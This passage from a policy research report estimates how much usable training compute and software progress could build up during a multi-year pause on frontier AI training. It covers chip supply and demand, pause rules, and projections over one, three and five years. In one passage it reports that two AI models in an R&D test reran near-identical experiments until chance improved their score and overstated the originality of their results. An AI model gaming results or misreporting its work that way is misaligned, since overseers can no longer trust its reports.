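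The gains from new methods could depend on scale too. Suppose a pause allows runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP, and researchers find a method that doubles efficiency at that size and whose gain grows 1.5 times with every tenfold increase in compute. In a 10²⁸ FLOP run after the pause, the gain would be 2 × 1.5⁴, or about 10 times, so measurements made during the pause would have understated it. But researchers would probably reject a method that was 20% less efficient at 10²⁴ FLOP, even if the same rate of increase would make it 4 times as efficient at 10²⁸. They would also keep some methods that later failed at larger scale. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale.

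These cases are harder to tell apart when a pause sets its limit lower. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restrictions on compute, including regulation, might substantially slow algorithmic progress and make important methods harder to discover. They also expect developers with large budgets to benefit most from new methods, which would limit how much software progress alone could widen access to the frontier.

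These conclusions are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. The total is sensitive to small changes in the fitted curves. Epoch AI's review, for example, was based on an earlier version of the paper and quoted a gain of more than 20,000 times. The experiments also leave out data quality, reasoning training and everything invented since 2023.

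### The argument that progress needs experiments

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which software progress slows when compute growth slows. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric developed by the AI evaluation group METR. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

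The model has two equations:

> time horizon = F(A × C)
>
> yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute, A is the gain from software and E is the compute spent on experiments. F is a function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing the second equation by A shows that software's growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow equally fast, so in the long run:

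> growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

If training and experiment compute grow together and F is a power law, the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

The model's most important assumption is that experiments are the only input to research. Adding researchers, human or AI, therefore has no effect in the model, so this assumption alone rules out rapid self-improvement by AI on a fixed supply of chips.

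Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained models of several sizes with nearly the same methods. If F is a power law, time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line, with the same slope for both families. After each model family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% with a correction for how the developers had balanced data and model size. The slope was 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

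The fit supports the equation linking effective compute to time horizon, although most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models. The fit provides no evidence on whether software progress depends on experiments, because the test held software constant.

To illustrate the model, the paper uses OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those forecasts, AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These delays assume slower growth in all of a company's research compute, whereas a training pause might not restrict experiments.

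The effect of a pause in this model therefore depends on the rules for experiments. If experiment compute kept growing at its old rate, so would software. If it stayed flat, software progress would fade gradually. With β set to 1 and an initial rate of 3.5 times a year, the total gain would be:

> gain after *t* years = 1 + 1.25*t*

The gain is 2.3 times after one year, 4.8 times after three and 7.3 times after five, compared with more than 500 times after five years at the old rate.

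An appendix to the paper adds researchers as a second input and estimates that labor makes up about two thirds of the combined effort. OpenAI's staff has been growing by about 1.6 times a year. If that continued while experiment compute stayed flat, the appendix's formula implies long-run software progress of about 1.35 times a year. The historical rate for a small run is coincidentally the same, but in both calculations progress is much slower when researchers don't get more compute.

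### The argument that ideas accumulate

The opposing view is that researchers can find ideas in small runs, save them and use them all as soon as a pause ends. Some evidence supports this. Most of the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested worked equally well at every size they tried, so a small run was enough to discover them. The research also takes little compute. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has used a language model of 124 million parameters to test whether AI agents can find better optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The starting recipe reaches a target loss in 3,290 steps, while the latest record claimed by people is 2,600.

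Recent history also suggests that progress can continue without ever larger training runs. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and it thought better data was the most likely reason. But developers were spending more on experiments during that time, so this is weak evidence about a pause that also limits experiments.

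Ideas developed during a pause would be unlikely to deliver their full gains at once. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the separate gains from each improvement multiplied to 21.7 times, but the improvements together delivered only 7.9 times. Ideas tested one by one over a five-year pause could also deliver less together than their separate gains suggest. Epoch AI gives human feedback training and reasoning training as examples of ideas that people could have had early but that would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Developers had to build larger models to find out that these ideas worked.

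The two arguments are partly compatible. Small improvements and better data can build up under a limit on training runs, while methods that depend on scale could not be tested until the pause ended. How much progress comes from each group is unknown, and the shares may have changed since 2023.

### Whether existing models could do the research

AI systems available at the start of a pause could keep working on better methods throughout it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a post-training method that would match a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each AI system had 3,000 hours of chip time.

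GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's score would have been 35% without correcting for how much its method slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques. Both systems also repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and they overstated the originality of their results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably read the original paper still fell short, so they also had difficulty carrying out a known idea. This is only one task, but it shows that the models could not yet be relied on to replace human researchers.

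A limit on large training runs would do little to restrict this kind of work, because 3,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization is about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

AI can speed up human researchers long before it can replace them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators who had spent eleven weeks at the company estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

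The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Doubling the rate of overall progress would require more than doubling the rate of software progress, since training compute also contributes to the total. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that software would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, and that researchers would have to be about 10 times as productive to achieve this with the same experiment compute.

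The acceleration may have another explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models but AI agents were still too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's similar jump in late 2025 could have come from the same improvement in training, adopted later. If so, the acceleration is poor evidence that existing models could sustain research through a pause.

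Even if AI did cause the acceleration, researchers disagree about how much depended on extra compute for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling from more labor alone rules out the strongest claims that compute limits research. Davidson still thinks compute could become the limit later, and that progress could be much slower if training runs stopped growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reasons that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more chips. After accounting for those chips, Tadepalli attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI. If Tadepalli is right, a pause that limited research compute would slow software progress considerably, even with capable AI assistants.

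A one-time boost from AI would also fade. Cotra explains that as ideas become harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the faster pace. If a pause kept AI systems at their present level, software progress would slow toward its earlier rate. But a limit on large runs would not entirely stop AI systems from improving. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, an AI system has already post-trained a smaller one, and developers could continue to improve existing models this way under many pause rules.

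### Three annual rates for a pause

No study has measured software progress during a pause, so any rate is a judgment. The three rates below are averages over the whole pause, measured against the best methods available when it begins. They are the software component of the one-, three- and five-year projections later in this report.

| Rate | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Gain after five years |
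|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.35× | 0.13 | 4.5× |
| Middle | 3× | 0.48 | about 240× |
| High | 10× | 1.0 | 100,000× |

The low rate applies if a pause also holds experiment compute flat. It comes from the version of the Whitfill model that includes researchers, and it assumes that staff still grows 1.6x a year. A hiring freeze, or a treaty that restricted research itself, could lower the rate further.

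Limiting the share of compute used for research would not be enough to produce this low rate. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates a slowdown in which a company cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. If the company's total compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, research compute would return to its old level in about 16 months. Rules would have to limit the absolute amount, or keep lowering the share, to hold research compute flat for several years.

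The middle rate assumes that researchers can still run experiments but that their compute grows half as fast as before. In the Whitfill model, that halves software growth measured in orders of magnitude, so Epoch AI's best guess of 10 times a year becomes about 3.2 times. Rounding down to 3 partly allows for the measured gains that come from larger runs or stronger models to distill. The resulting rate happens to match the 2024 estimate for pretraining, but it is slower than the pace Epoch AI thinks developers have reached since then.

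The high rate is Epoch AI's best guess, with no slowdown during the pause. This would require plenty of compute for experiments, and enough help from better data and AI assistants to make up for the lack of larger training runs. Software could progress even faster for a while, since Epoch AI's range goes up to 50 times a year and the acceleration at Anthropic came after that estimate.

Software progress of ten times a year is much harder to believe over five years than over one. After five years at that rate, a result that originally took a Grok 4-sized training run would take only about 3,500 hours on a single H100, roughly the chip time that each model had in Epoch AI's test.

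## Whether chips would still be built during a pause

Developers use AI chips to train frontier models, run research experiments and serve customers. A pause would end only some of these uses, so whether the hardware trend continues depends on which ones it forbids and how much each adds to demand for chips.

### What the chips are used for

Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, open models that anyone can download, image and video generators, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. A pause on frontier training would not directly affect any of these.

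AI developers themselves spent more on compute for research and training than on compute for customers in 2025, at least at the three companies for which Epoch AI found enough data:

| Company and period | Research and training compute | Compute for customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
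| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their figures when they listed their shares. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections. OpenAI's split seems to have been similar to Anthropic's. Its projected $9 billion for research compute in 2025 was about 56% of the $16 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing that year. No comparable split is available for 2026.

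A rule that stopped only the largest training runs would leave nearly all present uses of AI chips untouched. If all five leading developers resembled Anthropic, frontier research and training used less than 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The final training runs used far less than that. At 40% utilization, a run the size of Grok 4's needs about 145,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. That is a little over 2% of what OpenAI's chips, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could do in a year. At 15% utilization, the low end of the range Epoch AI assumes for pretraining when it estimates training costs, the share would be about 6%.

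### Demand from customers

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that paying customers could keep construction going. In 2025 the company spent about $1.50 on compute for every dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent less than 60 cents. Its revenue that quarter was $17.0 billion (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure (Epoch AI, *Leading AI companies*). Revenue now covers all of Anthropic's compute, including compute used for research, even though its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with about threefold at OpenAI.

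Demand also appears to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the two in tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. It estimates supply from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model, they could produce an estimated 20 billion tokens a second for requests of ordinary length and 500 million for very long ones. Epoch AI adjusted these figures to fit 111 real test runs, and it expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year. Meanwhile, the number of tokens that Google processes has grown about tenfold in a year, and so has the estimated total for all providers.

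The gap between tenfold and 3.4-fold is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because providers did process these tokens with the chips available. They must have used smaller or more efficient models, or moved chips from other work. Epoch AI warns that it does not know which models produced the tokens and that price changes affected demand. The 30% rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 is more direct evidence that buyers wanted more computing power than they could get. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that the largest cloud companies could not meet full demand even with nearly $700 billion of capital spending planned for the year.

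Demand could still grow during a pause as more people started using existing models. Epoch AI cites a 2025 survey in which only 47% of software developers used AI every day. It also estimates that software engineers worldwide who use AI daily would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if they all used it as heavily as Meta's staff do, or as some Apple engineers are allowed to. The top of that range is eight times what the Blackwell chips could produce at the end of 2025 when handling very long requests.

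A pause that stopped research as well as training would free chips for these customers. If Anthropic had moved all its research compute to customers in 2025, it would have had 2.5 times as much compute for serving them. If demand tripled every year, it would take about ten months to use up the extra capacity, and until then the company would have less reason to order new chips. Orders could therefore dip early in a pause even if customer demand stayed strong.

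Existing contracts would soften such a dip. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute. Spread evenly over 20 years, that is about $45 billion a year, only slightly more than Anthropic spends now. The commitments could support growth for several years if most of the payments fall early, but otherwise they would do little more than keep spending near its current level. OpenAI also reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

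### Money from investors

Developers plan to build much more than their current customers pay for. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned projects worth tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond the leading developers' current profits. OpenAI depends more on outside money than Anthropic does. Its annualized revenue was just over $40 billion in August 2026 (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026), while it planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year. Investors who cover such a gap are paying for growth, most of which they may expect to come from models that do not exist yet.

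Anthropic's plans also depend on better models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share-listing documents that its core business plan is to have AI systems improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. A pause would forbid much of the plan, but it would not leave the company short of money right away. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough for more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending.

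Revenue may also stop growing when models stop improving. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, slow by its own standards, and Mowshowitz thinks this was because its models had fallen behind competitors' models. But customers who switched to a competitor still needed chips. The slowdown is evidence that new models move customers between companies, but it doesn't show how total demand would change if every company's models stopped improving.

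Demand also comes from a narrower group of users than the totals suggest. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans attributes the shortage of early 2026 mainly to software development. If supply keeps growing 3.4 times a year, it would rise eightfold in about 20 months, enough to cover even the highest estimate of what software engineers would need. Each engineer could come to use much more, but keeping construction on trend for five years would probably require other professions to adopt AI just as heavily. It is uncertain whether they would with the models available when the pause began.

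A pause could also reduce developers' profits. Evans expects AI models to become a low-margin commodity, and if frontier models stopped improving, weaker companies could catch up and compete on price. Cheaper AI would bring in more users. Axios reports that total spending has kept rising because usage has grown faster than costs have fallen, but this happened while models were improving quickly. Axios also cites a Bloomberg report that demand for OpenAI's shares weakened after the company spent heavily on compute, which suggests that investors can lose patience even without a pause.

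Chip production would depend largely on how long investors expected the pause to last. An indefinite pause would give them nothing to prepare for. If they knew it would end in three years, they would have a reason to prepare for the restart but little reason to buy chips early, because at the current rate of improvement a dollar buys about 3.3 times as much computing power after three years. They would do better to build the data centers first and order the chips near the end, so chip orders could fall at first and then surge.

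### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Nobody can observe how investors would behave in a multi-year pause until one happens, but some evidence could be collected beforehand. The most useful would be a current breakdown of compute spending and the profit developers make from serving customers. If this profit covers the cost of new chips without investors' money, construction has a good chance of continuing. The 2025 figures can't be used to settle this for 2026, because spending has changed relative to revenue. Anthropic's reported profit margin implied that serving customers cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, but by the third quarter of 2026 all of its compute together cost less than 60 cents per dollar of revenue.

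Another test is whether use of a model keeps growing at steady prices when its successor is late. If it does, that would support the view that adoption can sustain demand. Anthropic's recent delay to its next training run is too short to provide much evidence.

Market prices after a credible pause announcement would also be informative. If investors had been paying mainly for future models, orders for new chips and prices in long-term contracts should fall first, while one-month chip rental prices would hold up. If research had been a large part of current demand, short-term rents would fall as well. Contracts that let buyers cancel if governments restrict training would be another sign that buyers were counting on future models.

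Anthropic's recent spending on compute is some evidence that demand from customers would keep chips in production during a pause. Rijo reports that Anthropic paid for $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. A company that pays extra for chips now must have an immediate use for them, although Anthropic may have used some of them for training.

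The evidence supports continued spending near the present level better than it supports continued growth. Customers already pay for a large share of the compute in use, but sustaining the growth trend requires new customers, uses and investment every year.

### What each kind of rule leaves growing

In the identity for the feasible run, utilization and duration would change little under any rule. The rules differ in what they do to the compute stock, the share that one developer can gather, and software progress:

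| Rule | Compute stock | Share for one run | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on run size only | Keeps rising | Can keep rising | Continues |
| All compute serves outside customers | Rises if customers pay for it | Tied up until the pause ends | Slows sharply |
| Limits on chip production and location | Level or shrinking | Small, unless a government takes over the sites | Depends on research rules |
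| Hardware grows, software held back | Keeps rising | Depends on monitoring | Slow by design |

**A cap on run size** interferes least with chip production. Developers could still experiment, refine existing models and serve customers, so they would still have most of their reasons to buy chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues note that a fixed cap weakens as software improves. At the middle rate of software progress, threefold a year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP after three years would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts regularly revise the cap, using tests that show when models reach a given level of performance with less compute. Lowering the cap would limit the models trained during the pause, but the chips and methods would still be available when the pause ended.

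**Reserving compute for outside customers** would do much more to slow software progress. Under the strictest option from the AI Futures Project, companies would have to leave chips idle if they had no customers for them. They would also agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from others. Experiments would stop, but the stock of chips could keep growing as long as customers paid.

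However, the chips might become less suited to training. When a model answers a request, it first processes the whole request at once, which mostly requires arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which mostly requires fast memory. If serving customers were the only permitted use, chipmakers would have more reason to prioritize memory. Epoch AI finds that the world's memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips move data in and out of memory, is already growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, compared with 3.4 for computing power. A dollar spent on chips designed this way could add less to the feasible run than the price-performance trend suggests.

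A milder version reserves 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results companies must publish, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would. For a company that had used 60% of its compute for research, effective capabilities research would fall to a sixth of its old level. With total compute growing 2.5 times a year, this research would return to its old level in about two years.

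Limits on chips directly affect the stock. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine caps on training with production quotas, export controls and a chip registry. They also discuss hardware that works only in fixed groups, which would stop an owner from linking many chips into a large training cluster. The draft treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence would gather chips in places where inspectors could monitor them. This would make secret training harder, but if the agreement collapsed, a government that took control of the sites could commit an unusually large share of its country's chips to a single training run.

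Plan A would **let hardware grow while holding software back**, which would leave the largest physical build-up for a given period if construction went as planned. It would modify data centers so that they can run models but not train them, which the AI Futures Project calls inference-only retrofitting. The faster owners could undo the changes, the less this would reduce the feasible training run. If they could do it in weeks, almost the whole stock of chips would be available for training soon after the agreement ended.

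The AI Futures Project acknowledges that, under its own approach, an international agreement could last for years or decades, and the compute kept away from capabilities research could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended. The group therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for Plan A. It considers this less important for a US-only pause, which it expects could last only about a year before China caught up.

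The same concern applies more strongly to a pause that restricts only training. The factories, the customers and most of the research would stay in place, so most of the build-up would go ahead. A thorough pause would limit chips as well, which would reduce the build-up, and chip production is concentrated enough to make this conceivable. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* notes that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But TSMC had planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, so governments would be asking it and its customers to give up a very large investment. A halt in production would also do nothing about chips already installed, which at the end of 2026 could support a training run about ten times the size of Grok 4's.

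A thorough pause could slow chip production even without a quota. The AI Futures Project thinks countries that had made no preparations might have to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily, because inspectors would have no other reliable way to check how the chips were used. The chips would remain intact but bring in no revenue, so their owners would have little reason to buy more.

### Four hardware paths

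The projections in the next section use four paths for the hardware:

- **Construction on trend:** new capacity keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024.
- **Flat spending:** buyers spend the same amount each year after inflation, so new capacity grows only with price-performance, by 49% a year.
- **Flat production:** chipmakers deliver the same computing power every year as in 2026.
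- **Halted production:** chipmakers deliver no new AI chips after the pause begins.

All four start from the rough estimates for the end of 2026, a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents, and 33 million added during the year. The table assumes that chips last six years. It gives the compute stock in millions of H100-equivalents, with the multiple of the starting stock in brackets.

| Path | After one year | After three years | After five years |
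|---|---|---|---|
| Construction on trend | 136 (2.6×) | 856 (16×) | 5,350 (about 100×) |
| Flat spending | 102 (1.9×) | 283 (5.3×) | 670 (13×) |
| Flat production | 86 (1.6×) | 150 (2.8×) | 198 (3.7×) |
| Halted production | 53 (1.0×) | 51 (0.97×) | 33 (0.62×) |

If chips lasted only three years, the trend path would still reach about 95 times the starting stock after five years, but the two lowest paths would be well below the figures in the table.

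Construction could plausibly stay on trend through a one-year pause, because companies have already ordered many of the chips and started on the buildings. Five years of growth on trend is hard to believe with or without a pause, because spending would have to grow about 13-fold. Epoch AI expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy, so spending in the final year would exceed a tenth of the world's present output.

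Flat spending is the most reasonable central path for a pause of three or five years that leaves companies free to serve customers. It assumes that existing demand keeps its value but that investors no longer pay for rapid expansion. A quota at the 2026 level would lead to something closer to flat production, and production would halt only under an enforced ban on making AI chips.

The flat-production path could also result from a severe loss of investor confidence that made spending fall every year. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, the same computing power would cost a third less each year, so by the fifth year buyers would be spending only about 14% of what they spent in 2026. If spending instead halved at the start of the pause and then stayed level, the stock would pass the flat-production path by the third year and reach about 350 million H100-equivalents after five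 years, more than six times its starting size.

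## Projected training runs after one, three and five years

Multiplying the four hardware paths by the three rates of software progress gives a range of projections for the end of a pause. These are this report's own calculations from published inputs, mostly Epoch AI's. They initially hold constant the share of the compute stock that one developer can gather, how fully it uses that compute and how long it trains, so the largest feasible run grows as fast as the stock.

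### From yearly deliveries to the stock

Set the stock at the start of the pause to 1. On the estimates for the end of 2026, the last year's deliveries make up 0.62 of it, close to the 0.6 that steady growth of 2.5 times a year would give. If new capacity then changes by a factor *g* each year, the stock after *n* years, before any retirements, is:

> stock = 1 + 0.62 × (g + g² + … + gⁿ)

If spending stays flat, yearly deliveries grow only with price-performance, so *g* is 1.49. Deliveries over the five years are 0.93, 1.38, 2.06, 3.07 and 4.57 times the starting stock, and the total stock reaches 1.9 times its starting size after one year, 5.4 times after three and 13 times after five. The corresponding multiples are 2.6, 16 and 101 if construction continues on trend (*g* = 2.5), and 1.6, 2.9 and 4.1 if production stays flat (*g* = 1).

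Retiring old chips lowers these totals by very different amounts. After five years, the stock as a multiple of its starting size would be:

| Path | No retirements | Six-year lifespan | Three-year lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction on trend | 101 | 101 | 95 |
| Flat spending | 13 | 12.6 | 9.7 |
| Flat production | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Halted production | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The shorter lifespan hardly changes the trend path, because 84% of that path's computing power would be less than two years old. If production stays flat, the shorter lifespan halves the result. The projections below assume a lifespan of six years.

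If spending stays flat, growth in the compute stock depends on how fast chips improve. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 36% to 66% for annual improvement in price-performance, which puts the stock after five years between 9 and 19 times its starting size. Buyers could also get more compute for their money by changing suppliers. In late 2025 Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, though that comparison uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and an outside customer would pay more.

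The trend path could run into physical limits even without a pause. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, splits growth in new capacity into more efficient chips (1.35 times a year) and more chip output (1.65 times). Dean expects a shortage of wafers, the silicon discs that chips are cut from, to slow output growth to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. New capacity would then grow about 1.7 times a year. Five years at that rate would give a stock about 20 times its starting size, much closer to the flat-spending path than to the trend path. But Dean's forecast has been low so far. It put the stock at 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, below the rough estimate of 53 million used here, so the wafer limit may arrive later or matter less.

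### Adding software progress

The table gives the feasible run in effective compute, as a multiple of what was feasible when the pause began:

| Hardware path | Software progress | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction on trend | High (10× a year) | 26 | 16,000 | 10 million |
| Construction on trend | Middle (3×) | 7.7 | 440 | 25,000 |
| Flat spending | Middle (3×) | 5.8 | 140 | 3,100 |
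| Flat spending | Low (1.35×) | 2.6 | 13 | 57 |
| Flat production | Middle (3×) | 4.9 | 76 | 910 |
| Flat production | Low (1.35×) | 2.2 | 7 | 17 |
| Halted production | Low (1.35×) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

If the rule caps run size but lets companies keep experimenting and serving customers, the most reasonable projections are about 8 times after one year, 140 times after three and 3,100 times after five. The one-year figure is based on construction staying on trend, and the other two are based on flat spending. If the rule also stops experiments, the second flat-spending row fits better, and the five-year figure falls to 57 times.

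Software accounts for most of the spread. After five years, the high rate gives about 22,000 times as much software progress as the low rate, while the trend path has about 160 times as many working chips as the path with halted production. Measured in orders of magnitude, the software range is about twice the hardware range for pauses of one, three and five years. Better evidence on how software progresses during a pause would therefore narrow the projections more than better chip counts would.

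The two inputs are also unlikely to vary independently. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, when growth in research compute slows, software progress slows in proportion. Most of that adjustment takes only months while compute is growing quickly. Suppose software improved tenfold a year while research compute grew fourfold a year, roughly the growth in OpenAI's total compute in 2024 and 2025. If research compute then grew only as fast as the world's stock, software would improve about 4.6-fold a year on the trend path, and effective compute would grow about 215,000-fold over five years. With flat spending, software would improve about 2.3-fold a year and effective compute would grow about 860-fold over five years. With flat production, the figures would be about 1.5-fold and 33-fold.

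At that point, the trend path has only 27 times as many chips as flat production, but this link makes its effective compute about 6,400 times as large. The link also suggests that the middle rate is slightly too high for a five-year pause with flat spending. But the calculation ignores the work of additional researchers, and software progress would take longer to slow down than the model's long-run formula implies.

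### One projection in FLOP

The largest known site, Colossus 2, has about 2.8% of the estimated world stock at the end of 2026. Suppose spending stays flat during a three-year pause and the largest site keeps the same share:

> 53 million × 5.3 × 2.8% ≈ 8 million H100-equivalents
>
> 8 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 40% × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

This 100-day run would use about 55 times as much compute as Grok 4's. The overhang in physical compute would be 1.7 orders of magnitude, but one of those comes from the gap between Grok 4 and what Colossus 2 could already do before the pause. Three years of software progress at the middle rate would add 1.4 orders of magnitude, for a total of 3.2 in effective compute.

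The same method gives a training run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP after one year on the trend path and 6.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP after five years of flat spending. A developer that could combine several sites might manage a run two or three times as large, since half of OpenAI's chips made up 5% to 8% of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

### Why the stock alone falls short of the old trend

If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, its historical rate, the largest run would have been far larger than the stock alone allows on any of these paths. The table compares physical compute only, as a multiple of the level when the pause began:

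| Case | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause, 5× a year | 5 | 125 | 3,125 |
| No pause, 3.4× a year | 3.4 | 39 | 454 |
| Pause, construction on trend | 2.6 | 16 | 101 |
| Pause, flat spending | 1.9 | 5.3 | 13 |
| Pause, flat production | 1.6 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Training runs used to grow faster than the stock of chips because developers also trained for longer and used a larger share of the chips. The computing power of all Nvidia chips in Epoch AI's records grew about 2.3 times a year from 2019. Longer runs contributed a factor of about 1.4 a year, which leaves about 1.55 for larger shares, higher utilization and lower-precision arithmetic. Dean expected the leading company's share of the world's compute to grow 1.5 times a year through 2027, which would account for nearly all of that remaining factor. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training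 has also risen faster than total spending on AI chips, at 3.5 times a year compared with about 1.7.

None of these extra sources of growth can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading developers that hold 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Fivefold annual growth would use up the available chips even sooner. After five years, a training run would be 3,125 times as large as what Colossus 2 can do, and would need about 4.7 billion H100-equivalents for 100 days, nearly 90% of the total stock on the trend path.

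The historical growth rate is too high to use for a five-year comparison. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* forecast that developers could keep up fivefold growth for only another one to two years, by giving training a larger fraction of their compute. The 3.4-fold row in the table extends Dean's forecast of the leading company's total compute, which ran only to 2027. Even at that slower rate, the run without a pause would be about 35 times as large after five years as the run with flat spending.

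A developer could make up some of this difference when the pause ends. If it had quadrupled its share of the stock and trained for nine months instead of 100 days, its run would be about 11 times as large as the table shows. The five-year figure would then be about 140 with flat spending, still less than a third of the slower no-pause case. On the trend path it would be about 1,100, which is larger than that case.

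### How long a run is worth continuing

The economic limit on run length comes from a simple trade-off, which *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* sets out. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date *T* and buys its hardware when it starts, at time *S*. Waiting gets it better hardware but leaves less time to use it:

> compute per dollar = (T − S) × H(S)

*H*(*S*) is the computing speed that a dollar buys at the start date, *S*. If *H* grows at a continuous rate *g*, compute per dollar is highest when the length of the run, *T* − *S*, is 1/*g*. If *g* is 0.281 a year, an early estimate for hardware alone, no run should last longer than 42.6 months.

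Software progress shortens this limit. Epoch AI used yearly gains of 1.35 times for hardware and 3 times for software. The sum of their logarithms is 1.40, so the limit is 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Putting in the newer figure for price-performance and the three rates of software progress gives:

| Hardware progress | Software progress | Longest worthwhile run |
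|---|---|---|
| 1.49× a year | 10× a year | 4.4 months |
| 1.49× a year | 3× a year | 8.0 months |
| 1.49× a year | 1.35× a year | 17 months |

The best length for a training run depends on how fast developers expect progress to be after the pause. If they expected slow progress, they could train for 17 months and use five times as much compute as in a 100-day run. But a restart might well bring a burst of new methods as developers tried at full scale what they had found in small experiments. That would favor short runs, as would competition to release the first new model.

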